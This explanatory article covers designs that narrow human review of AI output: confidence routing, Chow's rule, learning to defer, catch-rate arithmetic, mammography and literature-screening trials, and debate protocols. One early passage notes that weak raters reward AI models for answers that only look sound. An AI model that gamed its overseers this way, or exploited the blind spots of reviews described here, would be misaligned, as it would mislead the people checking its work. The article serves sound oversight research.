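# Narrowing what a human reviewer must decide: designs, and their effect on accuracy and speed

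## What narrowing a review means and how to judge it

Organisations that use AI systems often ask a person to check the output before anyone relies on it. Narrowing a review means redesigning that check so the person has less to decide, either because software settles some outputs alone or because it cuts each one down to the part that matters. The aim is to save time and attention without letting more errors through.

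Suppose an AI system has read an article about the capercaillie, a threatened grouse of the Scottish Highlands, and filled in a table with the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the bird, the main finding and the recommended actions. A reviewer can compare the whole table with the whole article. Or software can pick out one doubtful entry, a claim that feeding the birds' predators raised breeding success by 35%, and show it beside the paragraph that reports the result. In that paragraph, nest predation fell from 53% to 22% and the number of chicks per hen rose by 130%. The reviewer now has a single *deciding question*, whether the paragraph supports the claim, and can answer it in seconds.

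*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 162 people judged AI-extracted answers, 30% of which were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had three paragraphs retrieved by a search algorithm, and the last had an AI-written explanation of the answer. The average time per correct judgement was 45.8 seconds with the full article, 33.0 with the paragraphs and 25.4 with the explanation. Accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the group with the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers when only 70% were right, compared with 71.5% for the full article and 64.7% for the paragraphs. Together, the accuracy and acceptance rates imply that people noticed roughly 74% of the wrong answers with the full article, 81% with the paragraphs and 40% with the explanation.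 The participants were members of the public reading popular science, and professional data curators might have accepted fewer wrong answers.

Reviewing time has not kept up with AI output, which makes it harder to read everything in full instead of narrowing the review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The volume of proposed code changes grew 3.1 times, while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. The rate at which developers later reversed changes stayed flat, so this coarse measure shows no sign of damage. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI output, argues that review becomes review in name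 only once volume persistently exceeds capacity.

The shortage also affects how developers build AI systems. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), points out that developers use human ratings to train, evaluate and monitor models. When raters cannot tell a sound answer from one that only looks sound, training rewards models for giving answers that look sound.

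### Fewer cases, or less of each case

A *case* is one item to be reviewed, such as a sentence, an image or a code change. A designer can narrow a review by sending fewer cases to a person, which is called *routing*, or by reducing how much of each case the person must examine. Jain and colleagues did both. Their raters checked single sentences from AI responses instead of whole responses, and an AI fact-checker decided every sentence where its confidence was above 0.62. That left 280 of 1,918 sentences for people.

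The number of cases is a poor measure of workload unless the cases are alike. Here the human work probably shrank by less than 85%, because the sentences that reached people were harder than the rest. The majority vote of the raters was right on 71.3% of them, against 80.6% across the full set. *Flow-by-Flow* makes a similar point about patent examiners, for whom an application with three claims and ten pages is a very different burden from one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty references.

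Routing and trimming also let errors through in different ways. Routing does so when software accepts a whole case and nobody reviews it. Trimming can do so even when a reviewer reads the case, because it may have removed the sentence that would have revealed the error.

### Cognitive load

*Cognitive load* is the mental effort a task demands. The theory comes from research on teaching. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) distinguishes *intrinsic* load, which comes from the complexity of the material, from *extraneous* load, which comes from the way the material is presented. In reviewing, intrinsic load is the effort of the judgement itself, such as working out whether fewer raided nests amount to better breeding. Extraneous load includes scrolling through an article to find the figure and flipping between two windows to compare wordings.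 A good narrowed review removes this searching so that the reviewer only has to judge. An interface that supplies a ready conclusion may remove some of the judging too, which is one way to interpret the result for AI explanations.

Intrinsic load depends on the reviewer as well as the case. Sweller and colleagues give the example of a long English word, which a fluent reader takes in as one item but a beginner has to assemble from many interacting marks. By the same reasoning, a change that the code's maintainer understands at a glance may overwhelm a newcomer, so no single fragment size will suit both.

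The bottleneck is *working memory*, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, a review, gives its capacity as seven chunks, plus or minus two, by George Miller's classic estimate, and four, plus or minus one, by Nelson Cowan's later revision. A chunk is a meaningful group, so 911 is one chunk to anyone who knows it as a telephone number. The contents last some 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them. Capacity also varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of about eight for digits, six for concrete words and fewer than two for shaded cubes. These limits apply to new information and largely vanish for what a person already knows well. A reviewer who takes half a minute to find the right paragraph may therefore have forgotten the exact wording of an unfamiliar claim. Long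 outputs make the problem worse. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), even experienced researchers can lose track of which statements came from evidence and which began as AI suggestions.

Most studies measure load with the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, each person also picks which scale in every pair matters more to their idea of workload, and those choices weight the average. Many researchers skip the weighting. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the weighted and unweighted versions, with contradictory results. She also saw no prospect yet of a "redline", a score above which workload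 is too high in any task. Scores are therefore most useful for comparing designs within one experiment.

Irons and colleagues used four of the six workload scales, scored from 0 to 20. Ratings averaged 11.6 for the full article, 9.7 for the paragraphs and 9.5 for the AI explanation. People found the explanation about as easy to use as the paragraphs, but they missed far more errors with it. Hart had already warned that workload ratings may not change with performance, and that a watching task can be very taxing even when it looks easy.

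NASA-TLX ratings also don't always track effort. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read Java code with and without a chatbot while a small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every few seconds. They pressed a button at each buzz, and a slower press indicated that the reading was taking up more of their capacity. With the chatbot, their reactions were 11.2% slower, but their NASA-TLX ratings did not change. They were still 6.9% slower in the quiz that followed, which everyone took without the chatbot. The group was small and made up of novices, and conversing with a chatbot differs from judging a fragment that software has prepared. Still, a NASA-TLX score is better read as a record of how hard the work felt, which may differ from the effort it took.

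### Reliance, calibration and throughput

*Over-reliance* means following a wrong AI output and doing worse as a result than one would have done unaided. *Under-reliance* means staying wrong although the AI output was right. Over-reliance has to be judged against unaided work because people also make mistakes on hard cases without AI. In one round of the DeepMind experiments, unassisted raters were right on 61.5% of the low-confidence sentences that the AI had misjudged. An assistant causes over-reliance on those sentences only if raters who use it score below 61.5%. Studies without an unaided group have to use rougher signs, such as an acceptance rate well above the share of outputs that are correct.

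*Calibration* is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated system is right on about 70% of the cases where its confidence is 70%. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded malformed runs, and measured its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave the most common verdict. Accuracy rose fairly closely with this share. Calibration matters when a designer sets a confidence level below which cases go to a person. It matters less when the designer has a fixed number of review slots to fill, because then only the ranking of cases counts, as Gulati and Wunder note in *Auditing the Judge* (2026). For example, halving every confidence score would not change which cases are reviewed.

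*Throughput*, the number of cases settled per hour of human time, is easy to overstate. The unassisted DeepMind raters produced 25.2 ratings an hour, but the researchers combined about 5.5 ratings per sentence into a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. At that rate, an hour of work settles fewer than five sentences. Routing also inflates throughput, because every case that software accepts without human review counts as settled in no human time.

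### The catch rate

What a review process exists to do is detect errors, and the share of all wrong cases that it detects is its *catch rate*. For a process in which only people detect errors, an identity governs it:

catch rate = share of errors that reach the reviewer × share of those that the reviewer notices

An invented example shows how the two terms can move in opposite directions. Of 10,000 cases, 500 are wrong. Under full review, a person spends four minutes on each case and notices 55% of the errors. Under narrowed review, software sends the person 1,500 cases containing 300 of the errors, and the person spends one minute on each case and notices 80% of those 300.

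| | Full review | Narrowed review |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a person sees | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Errors that reach the person | 500 (100%) | 300 (60%) |
| Share of those noticed | 55% | 80% |
| Errors caught | 275 | 240 |
| Catch rate | 55% | 48% |
| Human time, in minutes | 40,000 | 1,500 |
| Cases settled per human hour | 15 | 400 |

The reviewer does much better, but the process catches fewer errors. An experiment that tested only the reviewer, on the 1,500 cases, would show a rise from 55% to 80% and leave out the 200 *unreviewed errors*, the wrong cases that software accepted and no person saw. Even a perfect reviewer could not catch these, so the process can catch at most 60% of errors. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) describes the same problem in a system where the second reviewer is itself an AI model. Errors that pass the initial screening never reach the later review, so the system's designers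 have to assess the screening's detection rate as well as the quality of the final result.

Gulati and Wunder calculate the error rate among unreviewed cases as π(1 − R)/(1 − b), where π is the error rate among all cases, R is the share of errors selected for review, and b is the share of cases selected. In the example, this is 0.05 × 0.40/0.85, or about 2.4%. The error rate among the cases the software accepts is therefore roughly half the overall rate of 5%, which may be good enough for product descriptions but unacceptable for drug doses.

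Whether catching 240 errors in 1,500 minutes is worse than catching 275 in 40,000 depends on how the saved time is used. Suppose the reviewer also reads a random 2,750 of the 8,500 accepted cases, at the old four minutes each. If the reviewer notices 55% of the errors there too, this adds about 35 catches and 11,000 minutes. The narrowed process then catches as many errors as full review in under a third of the time. The 55% assumption is generous, because errors that the software missed may also be harder for people to notice. But the calculation shows that the narrowed process catches fewer errors because it uses almost none of the time it saves.

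The share of errors noticed has to be measured on the errors that reach the reviewer, in the form the reviewer sees them. A share measured under full review, or on easier cases, cannot simply be used in the identity. When a design removes material from cases as well as routing them, an error whose evidence was removed counts as not having reached the reviewer, even though the case did.

The identity also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who rejected everything would notice every error but still be useless. In the DeepMind data, the AI's verdict was wrong on 12.3% of all 1,918 sentences and on 39.5% of the 280 that went to people, so about 47% of its errors reached a human rater. If raters corrected 61.5% of those, as unassisted individuals did in the later round, the catch rate would be about 29%. But that rate doesn't count good work rejected by mistake, and the same individuals were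 wrong on 28.7% of the low-confidence sentences that the AI had judged correctly. Replacing the AI's verdicts on the 280 sentences with unassisted majority votes raised accuracy over the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

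## Deciding which cases reach a person

The first term of the catch rate, the share of errors that reach the reviewer, depends on how software picks the cases. In the simplest scheme, it gives each case a confidence score, accepts every output that scores above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Machine-learning researchers call this *selective prediction*, or classification with a reject option, because the system can leave a case undecided. The system's *coverage* is the share of cases it decides without human review.

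### From a confidence score to a threshold

The designer first needs a score for each case. A classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of several categories, gives every category a probability, and the usual score is the highest probability. A language model that writes out a verdict produces no single obvious score, so Jain and colleagues used agreement between repeated runs.

The designer next checks calibration on cases with known answers that were not used in training. The designer groups these cases by confidence score and compares each group's average score with the share of outputs that were right. If a system is right on only 85% of the cases it scores at 95%, the designer can treat a score of 95% as 85% from then on. This correction can fail on new data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a feasibility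 study in which Google's mammography AI ran at 12 sites on 9,266 cases. The incoming scans differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating.

The threshold itself follows from two costs. Let an undetected error cost L and a review cost C, and assume for now that the reviewer always finds the right answer. If the AI is right with probability p, accepting its output costs (1 − p)L on average, while a review costs C. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when

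(1 − p)L > C, or equivalently p < 1 − C/L

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow set out in papers from 1957 and 1970. If a review costs $2 and an undetected error costs $40, a person should review every case in which the system's confidence is below 95%. The threshold falls to 80% if an error costs $10 and rises to 99.8% if it costs $1,000. *Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on when AI systems should hand over a task, concludes that the threshold is an economic quantity, and that a system is badly built if nobody can change its threshold when the stakes change.

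Any threshold implies how much worse an undetected error is than a review, even if nobody has worked it out. Sending people every case below 90% confidence treats an undetected error as ten times as bad as a review. Designers often start instead from the workload their reviewers can handle. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, reports that one 2023 study chose its cut-off in advance so that software would clear about half of all scans. Another took its cut-off from a separate set of development data.

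Chow's rule only needs a score that puts each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when C/L is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, because both exceed 0.8. This partly answers the objection in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Putting cases on the correct side is feasible when the threshold is 80%, but much harder at 99.8%, where a designer needs many hundreds of test cases just to tell 99.8% from 99%.

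### Predicting when the reviewer will be right

Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss C to each review, but reviewers also make mistakes. If an error carries a loss L and the reviewer is right on a given case with probability h, the expected loss from a review is C + (1 − h)L. A review therefore lowers the expected loss only when p, the AI's probability of being right, is below h − C/L. When C is small compared with L, this roughly means sending the case to the reviewer if they are more likely than the AI to be right.

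*Learning to defer* trains a system to make that comparison case by case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) sets out the standard version, in which the system hands over a case when the reviewer is at least as likely as the AI to be right. Suppose the AI is 70% sure of one case, on which the reviewer would be right 60% of the time, and 90% sure of another, on which the reviewer would be right 98% of the time. The system keeps the first case and hands over the second, whereas a fixed confidence threshold of 80% would hand over the first and keep the second.

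Training such a system requires cases with both the true answer and the reviewer's own answer. The system receives a penalty of one for each wrong answer, whether its own or the reviewer's on a case it handed over. A method that Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published in 2020 adds "defer" to the ordinary categories as a possible answer. During training, it raises the score for deferring only on cases the reviewer got right. The main burden is collecting the data, because the reviewer must answer even cases that the AI will later handle alone.

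The reviewer's reliability also changes over time. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Their system decides more cases itself when the reviewer's recent record worsens. It outperformed standard learning to defer on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the reviewers were simulated. In real use, the record would cover only the decisions that someone later verified.

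Routing can also affect accuracy by changing the mix of cases people see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three routing methods on chest X-rays, with one category making up only 3.21% of the training images. When the methods sent people about 10% of all images, they sent 38% to 48% of those in the rare category. The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each. People who received a very uneven mix were less accurate on the more common type of galaxy, whichever type that was. Exploratory analyses suggest that they expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers, as students do when several answers in a row are B. If so, telling reviewers what mix to expect should help.

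Selective prediction and learning to defer are easy to confuse with *active learning*, which also picks cases for people, often those where the model is least sure. Active learning is a training method, so it picks the cases whose labels would improve the model most, and the cases it skips don't need an answer. If a model is unsure about ten nearly identical cases, labeling the last nine would improve the model little, but a review process needs a correct answer for all ten.

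### A fact-checking experiment

In the first wave of the DeepMind study, 475 people recruited online checked sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. The majority verdict of three specially trained raters served as the correct answer for each sentence. Sending the recruits the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. This improved accuracy even though the recruits' majority vote was less accurate than the AI over the full set, at 80.6% (or 84.7% in the paper's appendix).

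The percentages imply the following counts, rounded to whole sentences.

| | Sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's verdict stands | 1,638 | 1,513 | 125 |
| People decide | 280 | 169 | 111 |
| Total | 1,918 | 1,682 | 236 |

Raters were right on about 200 of the 280 sentences they reviewed, about 30 more than the AI. They did not review the AI's other 125 errors, so combined accuracy would have been 1,793 out of 1,918, or 93.5%, even if the raters had made no mistakes. Later rounds gave raters various forms of AI assistance, and the best combined accuracy was 91.3%.

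The 280 sentences took about 1,540 ratings, or 61 hours at the raters' average pace. That is about two hours for each additional correct verdict, and probably more, since these sentences were harder than average. In the next round, individual raters without assistance were right on 67.3% of the same 280 sentences, a net gain of about 19 correct verdicts over the AI. One rating per sentence would take about 11 hours, so it would achieve over 60% of the gain in less than a fifth of the time.

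Sending people more sentences would have raised accuracy only up to a point. Routing was more accurate than the AI alone only at thresholds below about 0.74. At higher confidence, the AI was more accurate than the raters, so they introduced more errors than they corrected. This is the same comparison between p and h, applied to whole bands of confidence instead of single cases.

Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which inflates the result. It is somewhat reassuring that a range of thresholds worked, and that more practised raters in a later wave brought the combined accuracy to 90.3% with the same threshold, though also on the same sentences. The fact-checker was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. A stronger fact-checker would leave fewer sentences where ordinary raters could improve on its verdict.

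### Mammography

Breast cancer screening offers the best evidence on routing in practice. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every scan, although the great majority of women have no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to screening with an AI system called Transpara, which scored each scan from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read scans with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Every scan therefore still reached a person, and the software determined only whether a second radiologist read it.

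*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Many are new or fast-growing, but others are cancers that readers missed.

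| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI could have reduced them sizeably or increased them modestly. The news site ecancer therefore went beyond the evidence when it reported that AI cut later diagnoses by 12%. The trial does show that any increase would be within the 20% margin the researchers had set in advance.

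Routing alone cannot explain the extra cancers detected, since removing a second reading gives people fewer chances to notice one. The radiologists also saw the AI's risk score and, after their own first look, its marks on suspicious areas in the riskier scans. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to make radiologists more cautious about calling women back from the low-risk group and more alert in the high-risk group. The trial tested the routing, scores and marks together, so a programme that copied only the routing could not count on the same result. The manufacturer had set the scores so that about a tenth of scans would fall at each level, but only 7.2% received a 10.

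A Spanish trial went further and left low-risk scans with no human reader. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, applied two procedures to the scans of the same 31,301 women. In the first, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the second, the AI system Transpara cleared every scan it scored 7 or less, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Radiologists using the second procedure did 63.6% fewer readings and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. The second procedure also led to 14.8% more women being called back, too many to meet the trial's standard for being no worse than usual practice.

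Counts published by the oncology news site OncoDaily split the catch rate into the share of cancers that reached radiologists and the share of those that radiologists found. The two procedures together found 252 cancers. In the AI procedure, software cleared 11 of these without human review, so 241 (95.6%) reached radiologists. They found 228 of the 241 (94.6%), which gives a catch rate of 90.5%. Standard double reading found 198 of the 252 (78.6%), so the AI procedure found 30 more cancers despite the 11 it lost through routing. These figures exclude cancers that both procedures missed, and the design could not measure interval cancers because every woman went through both procedures.

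The size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pooled MASAI with two other prospective studies and found a detection ratio of 1.13 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55). It advises against using that figure because the studies tested different uses of AI. One, for example, replaced a radiologist with AI, and another gave AI support to radiologists who were already reading alone. Results from one routing design are therefore weak evidence of how another would perform.

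### Screening documents

A systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, starts with a search that returns far more papers than the review needs. *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) cites field data with a median of 2,928 titles and abstracts to screen per review. About 8% go on to a full reading, and 1% end up in the review. Lawyers face a similar task when one side in a lawsuit must find and hand over the relevant documents from a large archive.

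Software can help by ranking the documents. With ASReview, an open-source tool, a person labels a few abstracts as relevant or irrelevant, and a simple model learns which words distinguish the two groups. The model ranks the remaining abstracts, the person labels those near the top, and the ranking updates with each new label. Active learning and routing overlap in this design, because each label both records a decision about a document and trains the model. Alternatively, a large language model can judge every abstract against written criteria in one pass and send people only those it accepts.

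Designers set a target for *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the process finds, which is equivalent to the catch rate for errors. Researchers who test screening tools often use a target of 95%. Legal targets can be lower, since a court may accept a reasonable search at a proportionate cost. In *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, a 2012 Virginia case in which a court allowed such software for one of the first times, the side producing the documents proposed 75%.

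The usual measure of savings is *work saved over sampling*. At 95% recall, it is the share of documents nobody has to read, minus the 5% that a person reading in random order could also have skipped. Kataoka and colleagues tested a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, on five public datasets of 1,038 to 5,628 records and measured savings of 46.3% to 89.3%. At those rates, a person would have to read between 5.7% and 48.7% of the records to find 95% of the relevant ones. This range is too wide for a team to plan its staffing from the average.

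When used as a simple filter, the model had a recall of 94% to 100%, but only 2% to 15% of the abstracts it accepted were relevant. In a search with 50 relevant studies, 94% recall means losing three. One large trial can change a review's conclusion and several small ones may not, so the effect depends on which three are lost. Kataoka and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 15 other screening models based on language models had an average recall of only 81%. They also found that the newest models they tried tended to accept fewer irrelevant abstracts but had lower recall. Missing relevant studies is worse than accepting irrelevant abstracts at this stage, so a team should retest its filter whenever it changes the model.

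With a ranked list, someone also has to decide when to stop reading. Researchers calculate published savings as if the reader stopped exactly when recall reached 95%, a point they can identify afterwards because they know every relevant document in the test set. In a live review, nobody knows how many relevant documents there are, so real savings will usually be smaller. A common rule of thumb is to stop after a fixed run of irrelevant documents, say 200. This rule fails when a group of relevant studies uses unusual vocabulary and ranks low.

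A more careful rule is to check a random sample of the unread documents, which lawyers call an elusion test. Suppose a team has read the top 2,000 of 4,000 abstracts and found 47 relevant ones. It then reads a random 300 of the remaining 2,000 and finds none. If 18 relevant abstracts were left, a sample of this size would miss all of them about 5% of the time, so recall could be as low as 47 out of 65, or 72%. When relevant documents are rare, a team has to read a large part of the unread pile to confirm a high recall, which uses up much of the time saved.

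### Confident errors

The main objection to routing by confidence is that it cannot catch errors the AI makes with high confidence. In the fact-checking experiment, 125 of the AI's 236 errors (53%) were of this kind. Agreement between repeated runs is especially weak here because it measures consistency, and a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in every run and receive a perfect score. *Removable Defects* cites a related 2016 result by Corinna Cortes and colleagues. When a system can choose only from a limited set of decision rules, a threshold on its own confidence is not always the best way to select which cases to hand over, and a separate function has to select them.

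Such errors are also hard to discover. The Spanish researchers know about the 11 cancers in the cleared scans because two radiologists read those scans under the other procedure. In routine use, nobody would have read the scans, and the cancers would have been found only through symptoms or at a later screening.

One remedy is to have people review a random sample of the accepted cases. In the DeepMind data, about one accepted sentence in 13 was wrong. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, a random audit would take nearly three hours of work for each error in the sample, and the raters would still have to notice the error. The Spanish trial had about one known cancer for every 1,800 cleared scans. Reviewers may also miss more problems when they are this rare. Pesenti and colleagues describe a *prevalence effect* in visual search, in which people overlook targets more often when they appear in no more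 than 10% of images. Random audits are a slow way to catch errors, but they can estimate how many are getting through, and the sample size depends on how precise that estimate has to be.

Another remedy is to run a second model on the accepted cases and send people the ones where the two models disagree. If the second model is also right 87.7% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it would flag about 110 of the 125 errors among the 1,638 accepted sentences. It would also flag about 186 correct verdicts, so people would review 576 sentences instead of 280. If the second model repeated half of the first model's mistakes, it would catch only about 62 of the errors. Models trained on similar data are likely to share some mistakes, so a designer should measure the overlap before adding the second model.

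*Removable Defects* argues, more optimistically, that recognising a task as beyond a system's abilities takes far less work than solving it. Its reason is that the work of detection grows only with the logarithm of 1/μ, where μ is the share of such tasks the detector misses, so each halving of the misses adds the same fixed amount. But the theorem behind this assumes that every further test supplies new evidence, and running the same model again, or a closely related one, may supply very little.

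In mammography, disagreements between human readers and AI can determine which scans people review again. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated replacing one of the two radiologists with AI on 275,900 past cases. The share of cases that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, but total human workload fell by 30.0% to 44.8%. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the GEMINI study, in which AI checked scans after the human readers had finished. When the AI disagreed with their decision to clear a woman, two or three senior readers looked again. This can catch people's mistakes as well as the AI's, but it adds work to full human review without replacing any of it.

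A designer can route cases by stakes as well as uncertainty. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the relative cost of a review, C/L, can differ from case to case. A hospital might then accept an AI's summary of a patient's diet at 80% confidence but require a person to check a drug dose unless confidence exceeds 99.8%. Reviewers can then focus on cases where an error would do most harm, but they will spend much of their time confirming correct outputs. Someone also has to estimate the stakes, and a dangerous case that looks routine will still get the lower threshold.

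Very high thresholds also need a finer score than many systems provide. In the DeepMind study, an average of about 33 of the 50 runs per sentence were usable, so one run with a different verdict lowered the confidence score by about three percentage points. The highest possible scores were therefore 100%, when all the runs gave the same verdict, and about 97%. A threshold of 99.8% would have accepted every unanimous verdict, including the wrong ones. Where errors would be most serious, it is safer to send every case to a person, whatever the score.

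MASAI kept one reader for every scan and used the AI score only to decide which scans got a second. This saved 44% of readings, compared with 64% in the Spanish trial, which used the same AI software. The difference is roughly the extra reading needed to have a person look at every scan, though the two trials also differed in how many people read the riskier scans.

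## Reducing a long argument to one question a person can judge

Routing determines which cases a person reviews, but some of those cases may still be too long to check. A change to a large program, for example, can run to thousands of lines. One way to shorten the work is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about the case. One defends it and the other looks for a flaw, until they have narrowed their disagreement to a point small enough for a person, the *judge*, to settle.

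Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming. One AI system writes a change to a program, and a second claims that a certain function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up which version is installed, without reading the rest of the change.

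### Halving a dispute

The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which illustrates it by counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 1,024. The right answer is 172, but the AI system defending an answer, the *defender*, states 173. It must also state how many primes lie in each half of the range, say 97 below 512 and 76 from 512 upwards. The judge checks only that 97 and 76 add up to 173.

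If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. The second system, the *challenger*, names the upper half, where the defender counted 76 primes but there are 75. The defender splits its 76 into 38 and 38, and the challenger names the upper part again, where the true count is 37. After ten halvings, one number is left, say 1,001, which the defender has counted as prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets 143 and rules against the defender. If the defender had given the right counts throughout, the challenger would have had no wrong half to name.

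Each doubling of the range adds one round. For all numbers below 2<sup>60</sup>, about a billion billion, the debate takes 60 rounds, while the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2<sup>30</sup>, or a billion, steps. The same procedure works for a long simulation. The defender states the result at the end and at the midpoint, the challenger names the half that contains an error, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about one step.

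### Why one line of argument can be enough

The full case for an answer is usually a tree, with several objections to each claim and several replies to each objection. A debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate does not cover other considerations, such as the beaches or the February temperatures. If the first system switched to Hawaii, it would lose, because it would have conceded that Alaska was not the best choice.

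One path is evidence about the whole tree only if both systems choose their strongest moves. A system that loses on its best path would presumably have lost on the others. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game, without being able to evaluate the moves. This reasoning assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat that as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If a refutation exists but is hard to find, the outcome may show only which system argued better.

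By the same argument, a debate should end when one system has no further statement that it expects to change the judge's mind. A judge who ends it on feeling convinced may miss the decisive reply. In the holiday debate, for example, the judge may feel sure of Bali after the second turn and of Alaska after the third.

Irving and colleagues describe the gain with complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the judge with a program H whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, such a judge can settle the problems in the class P. If one AI system supplies an answer and the judge only checks it, the judge can settle those in NP. With one statement x from the defender and one reply y from the challenger, the defender has a winning strategy when

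∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there exists a statement x that makes the judge accept, no matter what the challenger replies. Every further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow as a power of the question's length, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. PSPACE includes the prime-counting problem and perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

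The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" used an image classifier as the judge. The classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels that two competing systems selected. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The systems could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them. The method depends on this, because two systems cannot usefully debate a fact, such as the result of a coin toss, if the judge never sees reliable evidence of it.

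### Cross-examination

Halving takes many turns. In *cross-examination*, the defender instead writes out all its steps at once, and the challenger points to one of them. This makes the defender's text much longer, but the judge reads almost none of it. The idea comes from research at OpenAI in late 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how little the judge has to read. It defines the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits the judge must read, across the input and the debaters' messages, for the honest debater to always be able to secure the right verdict. The length of the messages does not count.

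Their main technique treats the disputed reasoning as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Suppose the defender claims the circuit outputs 0.

1. The defender writes down the output of every gate.
2. The challenger names a gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. If the defender wrote 1 for the final gate, the challenger can name that gate instead.
3. The judge reads which gate the challenger named, then the values of its output and two inputs, and checks them against the rule for that gate.

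Identifying one of s gates takes log₂(s) bits, and the gate's two inputs and output take one bit each, so the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a circuit of 2<sup>20</sup> gates, just over a million, that is 23 bits. The judge answers one question, whether the output follows from the two inputs.

The method works because a wrong result requires at least one wrong step. If the true output is 0, an honest defender writes the correct value at every step, and the challenger cannot find a broken rule. If the true output is 1, a defender who ends in 0 must have broken a rule somewhere, because correct steps from the real input would end in 1. The first wrong value breaks its gate's rule, since the values it depends on are correct.

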